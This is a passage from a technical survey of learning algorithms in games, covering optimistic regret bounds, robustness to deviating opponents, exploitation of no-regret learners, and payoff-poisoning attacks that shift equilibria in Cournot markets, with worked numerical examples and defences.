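The middle sum measures surprise, the largest error in each round's predicted payoffs. The last sum measures movement, how much the player's own probabilities change between rounds. A player's payoffs change only when the opponent moves, so one player's surprise is at most the other's movement. With η = 1/4, surprise has a weight of 1/4 and movement a weight of −1, so the movement terms more than cancel the surprise terms when we add the two players' bounds. This leaves 8 ln k plus a small constant, however long the game lasts.

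With two actions each, the players' regrets add up to at most about 6, so after 10,000 rounds their average play is within 0.0006 of equilibrium, compared with the 0.033 that exponential weights guaranteed. The guaranteed distance from equilibrium shrinks as 1/T instead of 1/√T. Each player's individual regret also stays bounded. The two regrets in a zero-sum game cannot add up to less than zero, so the surplus movement terms cannot exceed about 6 either, which limits the total squared movement of both players to about 8 over the whole run.

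In other games the regrets can add up to less than zero, and one player's negative regret can offset another's large positive one. The bound on individual regret in general games fell from order T^(1/4) in 2015 to log T by 2022. *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) removed the dependence on T. But its bound for N players contains the factor (N + 1)²¹, whose exponent Liu and colleagues did not try to make small. For two players with two actions each, the bound comes to about 200 billion even if the unspecified leading constant is 1, so it guarantees nothing in runs of fewer rounds.

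### An opponent that defeats the prediction

The fast rate depends on a cancellation that requires both players to follow the algorithm. If the opponent ignores the algorithm, its strategy can change sharply in every round, and nothing offsets the learner's prediction errors.

Suppose two players play matching pennies, with a payoff of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. The matching player uses the optimistic algorithm with η = 1/4, and the opponent alternates between heads and tails. After the opponent shows heads, the learner plays heads with probability 0.62, but the opponent then shows tails. After tails, the learner is more likely to play tails, but the opponent shows heads. The learner wins about 41% of rounds, whereas always showing heads would have won 50%. This shortfall of about 0.09 a round continues for as long as the opponent alternates, and adds up to about 92,000 over a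 million rounds.

In 2015, Syrgkanis and colleagues added a safeguard that keeps regret at order √T against any opponent. The learner monitors how much play has varied and, once the variation passes a threshold, switches permanently to a learning rate of order 1/√T. Newer fast algorithms include equally strong protection. The one in *Cautious Optimism* (2025) checks for signs that its opponents are not playing as expected. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (2026) gives an explicit worst-case regret bound, which is about 35,000 for two players, two actions and a million rounds.

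Tsuchiya and colleagues object that a permanent switch is too pessimistic. An opponent who departs from the algorithm only briefly at the start can trigger it, and the learner then has only the slow guarantee, even if the opponent follows the algorithm in every later round.

### Measuring departures

Their alternative is a guarantee that weakens gradually. Let x̂ₜ be the strategy that a player's algorithm suggests in round t and xₜ the strategy the player actually uses. The player's cumulative deviation is

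D = Σₜ Σₐ |xₜ(a) − x̂ₜ(a)|

where a runs over the actions. A player who shows heads when the algorithm suggests an even mixture adds 1 to D, and one who replaces a certain heads with a certain tails adds 2. D can therefore reach 2T, in which case the opponent is as unconstrained as a Byzantine agent. The model also allows for falsified payoffs, which can move the equilibrium itself, but in what follows the players observe true payoffs.

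In a two-player zero-sum game with deviations D₁ and D₂, the first player's regret is at most of order

√((ln k + D₁ + D₂) ln k) + D₁

and never more than order √(T ln k) + D₁. The second player's bound is the same with the roles exchanged. A player's own deviation thus adds to its regret in full, while the opponent's deviation appears only under the square root.

The difference arises because regret is measured against the best fixed action given the opponent's actual play. A learner that moves probability from a good action to a bad one loses payoff directly. When the opponent departs, both the learner's payoffs and the benchmark change, so the departure increases regret only by making payoffs harder to predict. N rounds of unpredictable payoffs need add only about √N to regret, just as the errors in N coin tosses partly cancel and typically total about √N.

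The proof follows the cancellation argument above:

1. The learner's surprise comes either from movement in the opponent's suggested strategies or from the opponent's departures, so it is at most a constant times P₂ + D₂, where P₂ is the total squared movement of those suggestions.
2. With a suitable learning rate, the regret of the first player's suggestions is of order √((ln k + P₂ + D₂) ln k), minus a constant times P₁.
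3. When we add the players' bounds, the subtracted terms grow faster than the square roots. The actual regrets cannot add up to less than zero, and they differ from those of the suggestions by at most D₁ + D₂. This limits P₁ + P₂ to order ln k + D₁ + D₂.
4. Substituting this limit into step 2 gives the square root, and the first player's own departures add D₁.

### Setting the learning rate without knowing the deviations

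Neither player needs to know D₁ or D₂, because each can observe its own surprise. Tsuchiya and colleagues set

ηₜ = √( (L/2) / (L + Sₜ) )

where L is the larger of ln k and 4, and Sₜ is the sum of all squared surprises before round t. While the predictions are good, Sₜ stays small and the learner keeps its high learning rate. When they fail, the rate falls and each further bad prediction does less damage.

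Against the alternating opponent in matching pennies, Sₜ grows by 1 each round and the rate falls roughly as √(2/t). The learner then loses about 1,060 over a million rounds instead of 92,000. If the opponent alternates for only 1,000 rounds and then follows the algorithm, Sₜ nearly stops growing and the rate stays near 0.045. If the opponent kept alternating for all million rounds, the rate would fall to around 0.001 and the learner would adapt far more slowly.

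The same rule gives a bound of order √(S ln k) against any opponent, where S is the total surprise over the run. A rival that ignores the algorithm but changes its strategy slowly therefore does little harm, even if its deviation D is very large.

### What the bound gives over a million rounds

The table applies the bounds to T = 1,000,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last column is the sum of the two regrets divided by T, which is an upper bound on how far the average play is from equilibrium.

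| Player 1's deviation | Player 2's deviation | Player 1's regret | Player 2's regret | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.000002 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 32 | 1,032 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,045 | 1,045 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,447 | 100,447 | 0.2 |

In the second row, the honest player has a regret of 32, whereas a permanent switch would guarantee only a regret of about 1,000. The average play is still 0.001 from equilibrium because the strategies the other player actually played were poor. With deviations of 1,000 each, the distance falls to 0.0002 after ten million rounds. If the players deviate by T/10 each, the distance stays at 0.2 however long they play.

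This last guarantee is weak because some games leave a permanent gap. Suppose one of a player's actions always pays 1 and another always pays 0. If the player uses the inferior action in one round out of twenty, each such round adds 2 to the deviation, for a total of T/10. The player loses 0.05 a round on average, and its average strategy never improves.

But a constant deviation is sometimes harmless. Suppose the owner of a matching-pennies program always moves five percentage points of probability from tails to heads. The total deviation is again T/10. The opponent's program responds to the extra heads, which makes heads do worse for the owner, so the owner's program lowers its suggested probability of heads towards 45%. The average probability of heads actually played returns to 50%, the equilibrium value. In the other game the program could not compensate, because it was already giving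 the inferior action almost no probability.

Tsuchiya and colleagues prove matching lower bounds that hold for any learning dynamics. The game with one inferior action shows that a player's own deviations can increase its regret by an amount of order D. For the √D bound, they use a game in which the second player has one column that is always best and two that are worse. Good algorithms almost always suggest the best column. If the second player instead picks one of the worse two at random in about D/2 rounds, the first player is in effect guessing D/2 coin tosses and cannot avoid regret of order √D. These lower bounds are for two-player zero-sum games, and the best possible dependence on deviations in larger games is not fully known.

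### Many players

The proof for two-player zero-sum games relies on the players' regrets summing to at least zero, which may not hold with more than two players or payoffs that do not sum to zero. Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore use swap regret, which is never negative for any player because the substitution rules it considers include changing nothing.

They use a construction by Blum and Mansour that runs a separate copy of the learning algorithm for each action. Copy a learns what the player should have played in the rounds, or fractions of rounds, assigned to action a. The player then looks for a mixed strategy that stays the same when each copy's recommendation is used to redistribute its action's probability. The player's swap regret equals the sum of the copies' ordinary regrets. Small changes in the recommendations could in principle cause a large change in this mixed strategy, which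 would make the opponents' predictions inaccurate. To prevent this, each copy uses its own adaptive learning rate and a regulariser that keeps every probability well away from zero.

For n players with at most k actions each and a total deviation of D_all, player i's swap regret is at most of order

n k^(5/2) ln T + √(D_all (nk² + k^(5/2)) ln T) + Dᵢ

and the middle term never exceeds k√(T ln T). As before, a player pays in full for its own departures and only a square root for everyone else's. Ignoring n and k, the average joint play is within (ln T + √(D_all ln T) + D_max)/T of a correlated equilibrium, where D_max is the largest deviation of any single player.

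The dependence on n and k matters in practice. With ten players, ten actions and a million honest rounds, the first term is about 44,000, while an older algorithm without the fast rate has a bound of order √(Tk ln k), or about 4,800. Ignoring constants, the fast algorithm's bound is smaller only in runs of more than a hundred million rounds.

### Payoffs on an unknown scale

These algorithms assume that every payoff lies in a known range, such as −1 to 1. If a firm measures profit in cents instead of dollars, all payoffs grow a hundredfold and the same algorithm behaves differently. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes this assumption for zero-sum games. Its method divides a constant by the total surprise of both players and uses the square root of the result as the learning rate. When payoffs grow a hundredfold, the learning rate shrinks a hundredfold,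 so the players' choices do not depend on the unit.

When both players are honest, each player's regret is at most 80 times the difference between the largest and smallest payoff in the game, for up to about 80,000 actions. When an opponent departs from the algorithm, this bound again grows with only the square root of the departures. The main version requires each player to know how much the other's payoffs have varied, which an uncooperative opponent might not reveal truthfully. The paper also gives a version that doesn't require players to share this information.

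In games with many players, the scale-invariant algorithm is less robust than its predecessor. Limiting the harm from falsified payoffs required a separate learning rate for each copy of the algorithm, and Tsuchiya and colleagues could not find a way to set these rates separately without knowing the scale of the payoffs.

### Convergence of the strategies themselves

All these results concern average play, not the strategies used in each round. Optimistic algorithms dampen the cycles that exponential weights produces in matching pennies, because a player that anticipates the opponent's next move stops shifting toward one action sooner. In the honest zero-sum game above, the players' total squared movement was at most 8 no matter how long the game ran, so the change in their strategies from one round to the next must approach zero.

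Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, prove that players' strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria even when players depart from the learning algorithm, provided each player's total deviation over an infinite run is finite. If the equilibria are also separated by some minimum distance, the strategies converge to a single one. These results cover optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader and a close relative, optimistic mirror descent, in games where some positively weighted sum of the players' regrets is never negative. Such games include two-player zero-sum games and harmonic games. In a harmonic game, whenever one player would gain by moving towards some combination of actions, others would gain by moving away from it.

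The second condition rules out play that drifts indefinitely along a continuous line of equilibria while getting ever closer to it. The proof also requires a smooth regulariser, and the entropy used in exponential weights is not smooth near zero probability. Zhou and colleagues show that in at least one of the first rounds, numbering on the order of 1/ε², the distance from equilibrium is at most about ε plus the size of that round's departure from the algorithm. They do not bound the time after which play stays close.

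The theorem on pointwise convergence requires the total deviation to be finite, which is a stricter condition than the one for convergence of averages. Suppose a player deviates by 1/t in round t. After a million rounds, the total deviation is about 14 and average play is very close to equilibrium. But the total grows without limit, so the theorem does not apply. If the deviations shrink as 1/t², their total never exceeds 1.7, so the theorem applies.

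### Exploiting a learner without regret

Tsuchiya and colleagues argue that their bounds give players a reason to follow the algorithm, since a departure raises the departing player's regret more than the opponent's. This argument is sound in a zero-sum game. If the game's value to the honest player is v per round, that player's total payoff over T rounds is at least vT minus its regret. An opponent who deviates by 10,000 can therefore gain only on the order of 100 in total.

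Outside zero-sum games, however, a player can have high regret and still earn more than it would by following the algorithm, because its actions change what the other player learns. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies an "optimizer" that knows how its opponent learns and plans accordingly. The benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most the optimizer could earn by publicly committing to a mixed strategy and letting the learner choose its best response. Under mild conditions on the game, the optimizer can earn essentially this value per round against any no-regret learner. To do so, it only has to play its Stackelberg strategy in every round, as *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) points out.

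The optimiser can earn more against many common learners. In the game below, the optimiser chooses the row and the learner chooses the column. Each cell lists the optimiser's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser gets a positive payoff only when it plays Down and the learner plays Right. If the optimiser commits to playing Down more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle to Right. If the optimiser commits to playing Down exactly half the time, the learner may choose Right, but the optimiser's gains and losses then cancel. The optimiser's Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

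Suppose the optimiser plays a million rounds against a learner that uses exponential weights. The optimiser plays Up for the first 500,000 rounds. The learner settles on Left and earns 50,000, while Middle's running total falls to −500,000. The optimiser then plays Down for the rest of the game. Left now loses 1 a round, and after about 50,000 rounds its total drops below Right's, which has stayed at 0. The learner switches to Right and stays there, because Middle now earns 1 a round but does not make up for its earlier losses until the very end. The optimiser collects 2 in each of about 450,000 rounds, an average of 0.9 a round over the whole game.

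The learner's guarantee holds throughout. The learner earns about 0 in total, as it would have by playing Middle or Right in every round, so its regret is close to zero. Play settles twice, first on Left and then on Right. The optimiser falsifies nothing and changes its action only once, so the learner's total surprise is tiny. The optimistic algorithm for zero-sum games would fail in the same way, because it ranks actions by nearly the same running totals.

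Deng and colleagues call such algorithms mean-based, meaning that they rarely play an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. They prove that in some games an optimiser can exceed its Stackelberg value by a constant amount per round against every mean-based learner. Finding the optimiser's best plan is a control problem, in which its actions steer the learner's running payoff totals. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (2024) raises the question of whether the optimiser can compute this plan efficiently.

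### What low swap regret changes

In the example, the learner's swap regret is about 450,000, because it would have gained 1 in each of those rounds by following the rule "wherever I played Right, play Middle". A learner with low swap regret would have moved from Right to Middle, where the optimiser earns −2, because the optimiser always played Down when the learner played Right.

In their general argument, Deng and colleagues group the rounds by the learner's action. If swap regret is low, the action in each large group must be nearly a best response to the optimiser's average play in that group. The optimiser therefore earns no more per round there than it would by committing to that average, and committing would earn it at most its Stackelberg value, V. Over all T rounds, it earns at most VT plus an amount sublinear in T.

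When the learner has only two actions, low ordinary regret guarantees low swap regret. The gain from swapping the two actions equals the sum of the gains from always playing the first and always playing the second, so if neither constant rule helps much, no swap does. This kind of exploitation is therefore possible only when the learner has at least three actions. It also cannot happen in constant-sum games, where the optimiser's Stackelberg value is the ordinary value of the game.

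Low swap regret limits the optimiser to its Stackelberg value, but this value is often higher than what it would earn at any Nash equilibrium. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) shows that in almost every two-player game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises), when both players have low swap regret, at least one could earn substantially more per round by committing to its Stackelberg strategy instead. The many-player algorithm of Tsuchiya and colleagues thus protects those who run it from exploitation beyond the Stackelberg value, but does not give every player a reason to run it.

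### Learners with a budget

A learner with limited money to spend, as most advertisers have, cannot guarantee low swap regret. Suppose a buyer can afford a purchase in half of T rounds. Each purchase is worth 0.5 in the first half of the game. In the second half, either every purchase is worth 1 or every purchase is worth nothing, and the buyer must decide how much to spend in the first half before it knows which. Whatever share it spends early, in one of the two cases it gets at least T/16 less value than a buyer who used the best fixed probability of purchase until the money ran out. Its regret per round therefore does not tend to zero.

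Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games*, replace low regret with two more modest goals. First, the learner should be non-manipulable, meaning that no optimiser can earn more than its budget-adjusted Stackelberg value plus a sublinear amount. Second, if the optimiser plays a fixed mixed strategy during each of a few long periods, the learner should do nearly as well in each period as the best response it can afford. The budget-adjusted value lets an optimiser with its own budget commit to two strategies in succession, because it can sometimes earn more by spending heavily for a while and sparingly afterwards.

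Some natural approaches fail even without budgets. Requiring low regret on every stretch of rounds is not enough, although it would seem to stop the optimiser from using old losses to hide a good action. Projected gradient ascent meets this requirement, yet in a game with three actions per player, an optimiser that switches whenever the learner becomes certain of an action earns about T/2 against it, compared with a Stackelberg value of T/3 over the run. Deterministic learners also fail, since in matching pennies an optimiser can simulate such a learner and win every round, while its Stackelberg value is one half.

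The algorithm of Fikioris and colleagues forecasts the payoffs and costs from the optimiser's play, then picks the best response within its budget. To prevent manipulation, the forecasts must be calibrated, meaning that over all the rounds in which the learner gave a particular response, the average forecast must match what happened. In the table game, this would stop the learner from repeatedly choosing Right while the optimiser plays Down. With a budget, the best response is usually a mixture of two actions, and there are infinitely many possible mixtures. The algorithm therefore tracks forecast errors as a function of the mixing weight instead of keeping a separate record for each mixture.

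This form of calibration alone does not ensure good performance. Two opposite forecasting errors can lead to the same cautious response and cancel in the average, so the learner never discovers that a better action is within budget. A further condition prevents this by giving errors about costs more weight when the budget is tight. The learner then never overspends, and both the optimiser's gain above the benchmark and the learner's regret in each steady period are at most of order √T. These bounds also grow with the number of actions and as the budget tightens, and they require the learner to see the payoff and cost of every action after each round.

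In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a much simpler learner is enough to limit an optimiser's gain. Fikioris and colleagues showed in earlier work that a bidder can set its bids by multiplying its valuations by a single number, raising that number after spending too little and lowering it after spending too much. Although this rule is deterministic, an optimiser gains at most order T^(2/3) above the benchmark under a mild assumption about how valuations are distributed.

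## Falsifying one player's payoffs to move the whole game's equilibrium

A group of learners can converge to the wrong point even when every player follows its algorithm, if one of them receives false payoffs. In the previous section's games, by contrast, learning failed because a player departed from its algorithm or exploited another's. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng et al., 2025) presents such a payoff attack for games in which learners normally converge to a unique Nash equilibrium. Under the attack, all players still converge, but to a different point, and the falsification needed per round shrinks towards zero.

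### Games with a single equilibrium

The attack applies to games with continuous choices, such as how much to produce. Let xᵢ be player i's choice, and let vᵢ(x) be the slope of its payoff in xᵢ when the players' choices are x. A positive slope means that the player would gain by raising its choice slightly. The game is β-strongly monotone, for some β > 0, if any two combinations of choices x and x′ satisfy

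Σᵢ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)(vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(x)) ≤ −β‖x′ − x‖²

Roughly, as the players move in some direction, their combined incentive to keep going that way weakens. Such a game cannot have two equilibria in the interior of the players' ranges, because all slopes would be zero at both, making the left side zero while the right side is negative.

Cournot competition is a standard example. Several firms make the same good, and the price falls as their total output rises. If firm i makes xᵢ units at a cost of c each, its profit is

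uᵢ(x) = xᵢ(a − b Σⱼ xⱼ) − cxᵢ

Yao and colleagues use a = 10, b = 0.05 and c = 1 in their experiments. If the other firms make S units in total, a firm earns the most profit by making 90 − S/2 units. With ten firms, each makes 180/11 ≈ 16.36 units at equilibrium, the price is 1.82, and each firm's profit is about 13.4. The game is strongly monotone with β = b, because the left side of the condition equals −b times the squared change in total output, minus b times the sum of the squared changes in each firm's output.

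The firms can reach this equilibrium without knowing the demand curve or even that they have rivals. Several algorithms converge in the last iterate when each firm sees only its own profit. With the fastest, MD-SCB, the expected squared distance from equilibrium falls as 1/√t, the best possible rate.

### A false profit report for one firm

The attacker picks one victim, say firm 1. In each round it sees every firm's output and then changes the profit that firm 1 observes, so it is a strong adversary. Let m be firm 1's true best response to the others' output. The attacker replaces the profit u₁(x₁) with

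ũ₁(x₁) = u₁(x₁ + δ) + u₁(m − δ) − u₁(m)

The first term shifts the profit curve left by δ, so firm 1 appears to earn most at m − δ. The other two terms lower the whole curve until the false profit at its peak equals the true profit at that output. They do not depend on firm 1's own output, so they leave its incentives unchanged.

In the Cournot example with δ = 5, the formula simplifies to

reported profit = true profit + 0.5 × (m − 5 − x₁)

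Firm 1 therefore responds as if each unit cost it 1.5 instead of 1. At the honest equilibrium, where m and x₁ are both 16.36, it earns a profit of 13.4 but observes 10.9. If it cuts its output to 11.36, it observes its true profit of 12.1, so it learns to produce less. The other firms expand in response, which lowers firm 1's best response further. Eventually firm 1 makes 7.27 units and each other firm makes 17.27. Firm 1's true best response is then 12.27, 5 units above its output, and its true profit is about 6.3.

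### Why every firm converges and the lies shrink

Under the attack, the firms are playing a Cournot game in which firm 1 has a higher unit cost and its reported profit includes an adjustment it cannot influence. The attack lowers the slope of firm 1's reported profit by 0.5 everywhere. The monotonicity condition depends only on differences between slopes, so it still holds with the same β. An algorithm that converges in every strongly monotone game therefore converges here too, but to the equilibrium of the altered game. The other nine firms receive their true profits throughout and respond correctly to what firm 1 does.

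At the new equilibrium, firm 1 makes exactly m − 5 units, so its reported profit equals its true profit. Until then, the attacker changes each report by half the distance between firm 1's output and m − 5, a distance that shrinks as the firms converge. If the attacker only slid the curve, without lowering it, firm 1 would behave the same way, but the attacker would have to add 1.25 to firm 1's profit in every round forever.

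For general games, Yao and colleagues prove that the altered game stays strongly monotone if the size of δ is below β/L, where L measures how much the curvature of the victim's payoff varies with the players' choices. In Cournot competition the curvature is constant, so L is zero and the game stays strongly monotone for any δ. The restriction matters in a Tullock contest, where players compete for a prize and each player's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. With n contestants, δ must be below order 1/n, and the guaranteed displacement of the equilibrium is only of order n^(−5/2).

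The attack also requires that the victim's choice can move far enough. With ten firms and δ = 10, firm 1's best response to the false payoffs would settle below zero, so it would stop producing. Its reported profit would then stay 1 below its true profit in every round, and the corruption per round would not vanish.

In the example with δ = 5, the general theorem's lower bound on the displacement is less than 1 unit, while the actual displacement, counting all firms, is about 9.5. The bound falls as 1/n in Cournot games, but the exact change in firm 1's output is 2nδ/(n + 1), which rises from 9.1 units with ten firms to 9.9 with a hundred.

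Yao and colleagues also show that an attacker who falsifies every firm's profit can move the Cournot equilibrium in any direction. By the same formula, though, this attacker can move it only slightly farther than one who falsifies a single firm's profit. The largest displacement is twice the combined size of the shifts, compared with 1.9 times for an attacker with one victim among ten firms.

The direction of the shift determines who loses. The table compares the honest equilibrium with two attacks on firm 1. With δ = −10, firm 1 behaves as if production were free.

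| | Honest | δ = 5 | δ = −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output | 16.4 | 7.3 | 34.5 |
| Each other firm's output | 16.4 | 17.3 | 14.5 |
| Price | 1.82 | 1.86 | 1.73 |
| Firm 1's true profit | 13.4 | 6.3 | 25.1 |
| Each other firm's profit | 13.4 | 14.9 | 10.6 |
| All firms' combined profit | 133.9 | 140.5 | 120.3 |

The first attack raises a rival's profit by 11%, which gives that rival a motive to carry it out. The second attack nearly doubles the deceived firm's profit, because the firm produces more and its rivals cut their own output in response. Customers then pay slightly less, and the firms earn less in total.

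### How much falsification the attack needs

The faster the players converge, the sooner the attacker can stop lying. Suppose that without an attack the players' choices xₜ approach the equilibrium x* at the rate

E‖xₜ − x*‖ᵖ ≤ Cᵖ t^(−pα)

where C is a constant and a larger α means faster convergence. Yao and colleagues prove that the expected total of the changes over T rounds is then at most of order

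T^(1 − pα/(p + 1))

For MD-SCB, p = 2 and α = 1/4, so the exponent is 5/6. Ignoring constants, that gives a total of 100,000 over a million rounds, or an average of 0.1 per round, which falls as the run gets longer. This is much more than is needed to mislead a single bandit learner with two arms, where a total of order log T is enough. A firm choosing from a continuous range keeps testing outputs near its current one, and the attacker must falsify those results too.

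The players can defend themselves by learning more slowly. Yao and colleagues analyse MD-SCB with a learning rate proportional to t^(−φ), where φ = 1/2 gives the fastest convergence and a larger φ means smaller steps. Suppose an attacker may falsify the payoffs of any players in any way, as long as the total up to each round t is at most of order t^ρ. The expected squared distance from the true equilibrium is then at most of the order of the largest of

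T^(φ − 1), T^(−φ) and T^(ρ − (φ + 1)/2)

The last term, which comes from the attack, tends to zero whenever ρ < (1 + φ)/2. The fastest version therefore withstands any budget that grows more slowly than T^0.75. The table applies the bounds to a million rounds, omitting constants.

| φ | α | Squared error if nobody attacks | Withstands budgets below | Attack proven to succeed with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
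| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.016 | 126,000 | 251,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 501,000 | 631,000 |

Slower learning helps because of how the algorithm estimates slopes. A firm tests a small random change in its output, then multiplies the observed profit by the direction of the change and divides by its size. A lie about the profit therefore distorts the estimate more when the test is smaller. In MD-SCB the size of the tests shrinks as t^(−(1 − φ)/2). After a million rounds, again ignoring constants, it is about 0.03 for φ = 0.5, which magnifies a lie about 32 times, and about 0.5 for φ = 0.9, which doubles it. Larger tests also keep the firm's output further from equilibrium, which slows convergence but forces the attacker to keep lying, much as constant random exploration does in a bandit problem.

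If the designer can bound the budget's exponent ρ, the choice φ = (2/3)(ρ + 1/2) restores convergence for any ρ below 1, with a squared error of order T^(−2(1 − ρ)/3). Convergence can still be very slow. For ρ = 0.9 the squared error falls as T^(−1/15), so reducing it tenfold takes 10¹⁵ times as many rounds. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning (2025)* describes a similar trade-off for a related algorithm, where the environment reacts to the learner's policy. Raising the learning rate speeds up convergence but makes the final result less accurate when the gradients are corrupted.

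The trade-off between speed and robustness applies to well-designed algorithms, and slowness alone does not make an algorithm robust. MAMD, an older method, converges more slowly (α = 1/6) than MD-SCB, but its proven bound covers only budgets below T^(2/3), and the analysis gives no way to raise that threshold by slowing MAMD further.

Delaying convergence takes less corruption than moving the equilibrium. An attacker can falsify payoffs for an initial stretch and then stop, leaving the players to recover. Yao and colleagues show that the fastest version of MD-SCB still converges at full speed when the corruption budget is at most T^0.25, and that a budget slightly above T^0.417 can slow any equally fast algorithm. Over T = 1,000,000 rounds, these thresholds are about 32 and 316.

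### The gap between the two bounds

The bounds do not determine the outcome for the fastest algorithms between T^0.75 and T^0.833. Yao and colleagues pose three open problems about this gap: finding the attack that needs the smallest budget against every algorithm of a given speed, finding the most robust algorithm of that speed, and determining whether an attacker gains an advantage by seeing the algorithm before designing the attack.

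A short calculation suggests that their attack needs less total change to the payoffs than their bound implies, which would close the gap. The calculation is inferred from their definitions and does not appear in the paper. In the Cournot example, each change to the reported profit is at most 1.25 times the firms' combined distance from the new equilibrium, and their proof gives a similar limit in general. The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, and that square root is of order t^(−1/4) for the fastest algorithms. The expected change in round t is therefore at most of order t^(−1/4), and the expected total over T rounds is at most of order T^0.75.

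The difference arises because the original proof handles unusually large distances separately and assumes the largest possible falsification in those rounds. For p = 2 and any α up to 1/4, the same calculation gives a total corruption of order T^(1 − α), which matches the level that MD-SCB withstands at that speed. If the calculation is right, no attack or algorithm can improve on these exponents, and an attacker gains no advantage in the exponents by seeing the algorithm first. Constants and logarithmic factors could still differ.

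The attacker also needs to observe the other firms' outputs and know the victim's whole profit function. Yao and colleagues regard needing the profit function as a limitation and suggest that an attacker might learn the function from past play.

### Experiments with 10, 50 and 100 firms

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on MD-SCB in Cournot games with 10, 50 and 100 firms, falsifying only firm 1's profits. They ran each simulation 20 times for more than 17,500 rounds, with the three learning rates in the table above. The distance from the honest equilibrium kept falling without an attack but levelled off under attack. The total falsification grew more slowly than the number of rounds and was smallest for the fastest-learning firms. Tests on MAMD, and on firms with different unit costs, gave similar results.

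The lies were large, however, and a firm that compared its reported profits with its bank balance would have noticed them. With ten firms, the plotted totals reach roughly 400,000, or more than 20 a round, whereas an honest firm earns 13.4 a round at equilibrium. A sublinear budget guarantees that the average lie eventually becomes negligible, but 17,500 rounds were not enough for that.

The main text of the paper gives the shift as δ = 10, but an appendix gives it as −10 for the same experiment. The appendix reports that combined profits fell, which agrees with the value of −10 in the earlier table. With MD-SCB, the displacement shrank as the number of firms grew, which the paper presents as support for its lower bound. But with δ = −10, the exact displacement is between 19 and 20 units for all three group sizes. The decline may instead have occurred because the runs had not yet converged,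 or because the shift was positive, in which case firm 1's output could fall only from 16.4, 3.5 or 1.8 units to zero. MAMD showed no clear trend. The experiments therefore support the claims that the equilibrium moves and that faster learners can be misled with less corruption, but they provide little evidence about whether larger groups are safer.

### Why regret bounds do not rule this out

Tsuchiya and colleagues show that in two-player zero-sum games, corruption adds at most order C/T to the distance between average play and a Nash equilibrium. C/T tends to zero when C is of order T^0.833, but a corruption budget of that size permanently moves the equilibrium in the Cournot game.

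To measure corruption, Tsuchiya and colleagues count the largest error over all of a player's actions in each round, while Yao and colleagues count only the error for the action played. Neither paper compares the two results, so the reconciliation that follows is an inference from their definitions of corruption.

At the new equilibrium with δ = 5, firm 1 produces 7.27 units, the only quantity at which its false profit equals its true profit. The false profit is 2.5 too low at 12.27 units, firm 1's true best response, and 21.4 too low at 50 units, the most a firm may produce in the experiments. If corruption is measured by the largest gap over all actions, it is therefore about 21.4 a round, or 21 million over a million rounds. C/T then stays constant as T grows, and the bound allows a permanent error far larger than the actual one, which is the 1.25 a round that firm 1 could gain by switching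 to 12.27 units.

The oracle attack on bandits requires little corruption for the same reason, since the attacker never has to falsify the payoffs of actions the learner does not take.

Tsuchiya and colleagues' theorem assumes finitely many actions and full feedback, so it does not formally cover the Cournot game. But the limit on the difference between true and observed regret does not depend on those assumptions. The difference in counting also suggests a defence, which is to give firm 1 reliable market data from which it can work out what other outputs would have earned. The attacker would then have to falsify those figures as well, in every round.

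### Moving the equilibrium without falsifying a payoff

A player can sometimes shift the equilibrium even if every reported payoff is true. *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda, 2026) studies learners that test small random changes to their actions, as in MD-SCB. The convergence proof assumes the players' tests are independent. If one player learns the direction of the other's test before acting, it can coordinate its own action with that test. The victim then attributes the combined effect to its own change alone.

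In the same Cournot market with only two firms and no limit on output, each firm makes 60 units at equilibrium and earns 180. Suppose that whenever firm 1 tests a change in output, firm 2 changes its own output in the same direction by half as much. Extra output from firm 1 then appears to lower the price more than it would alone, so firm 1 learns to produce less. By Tang and colleagues' formula, firm 1 settles at 45 units and firm 2 at 67.5. Firm 2's profit rises to about 228, while firm 1's falls to about 152.

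In general, if the players minimise costs J₁ and J₂, the victim's average estimate of its slope becomes

∇₁J₁ + cΓᵀ∇₂J₁

plus an error that shrinks with the size of the tests. Here c is how strongly the deceiver reacts, and Γ describes how closely the leaked signal follows the victim's test. The second term does not shrink with the tests, so even tiny coordinated movements shift the equilibrium by a fixed amount. Tang and colleagues prove that if the second term is small enough to keep the altered game strongly monotone, the players converge to a neighbourhood of its equilibrium at the best rate known for the honest game.

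The deception can work even when the deceiver's signal is noisy and incomplete. In a simulated game in which two players divide their demand between two resources, the deceiver intercepted the victim's test in 75% of rounds, with added noise, and the new equilibrium still lowered the deceiver's cost by about 1.15. Three simple defences brought play, averaged over 300 runs, back close to the true equilibrium: delaying the leaked signal by one round, having the victim draw a new test after the leak, and having the victim secretly reverse the test's direction half the time. Each defence removes the correlation between the signal and the test the victim carries out.

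This attack has a corruption budget of zero under either way of counting payoff errors. It violates an assumption about the deceiver's behaviour, so a guarantee that allows only for false payoffs does not protect against it.

### Redesigning a game

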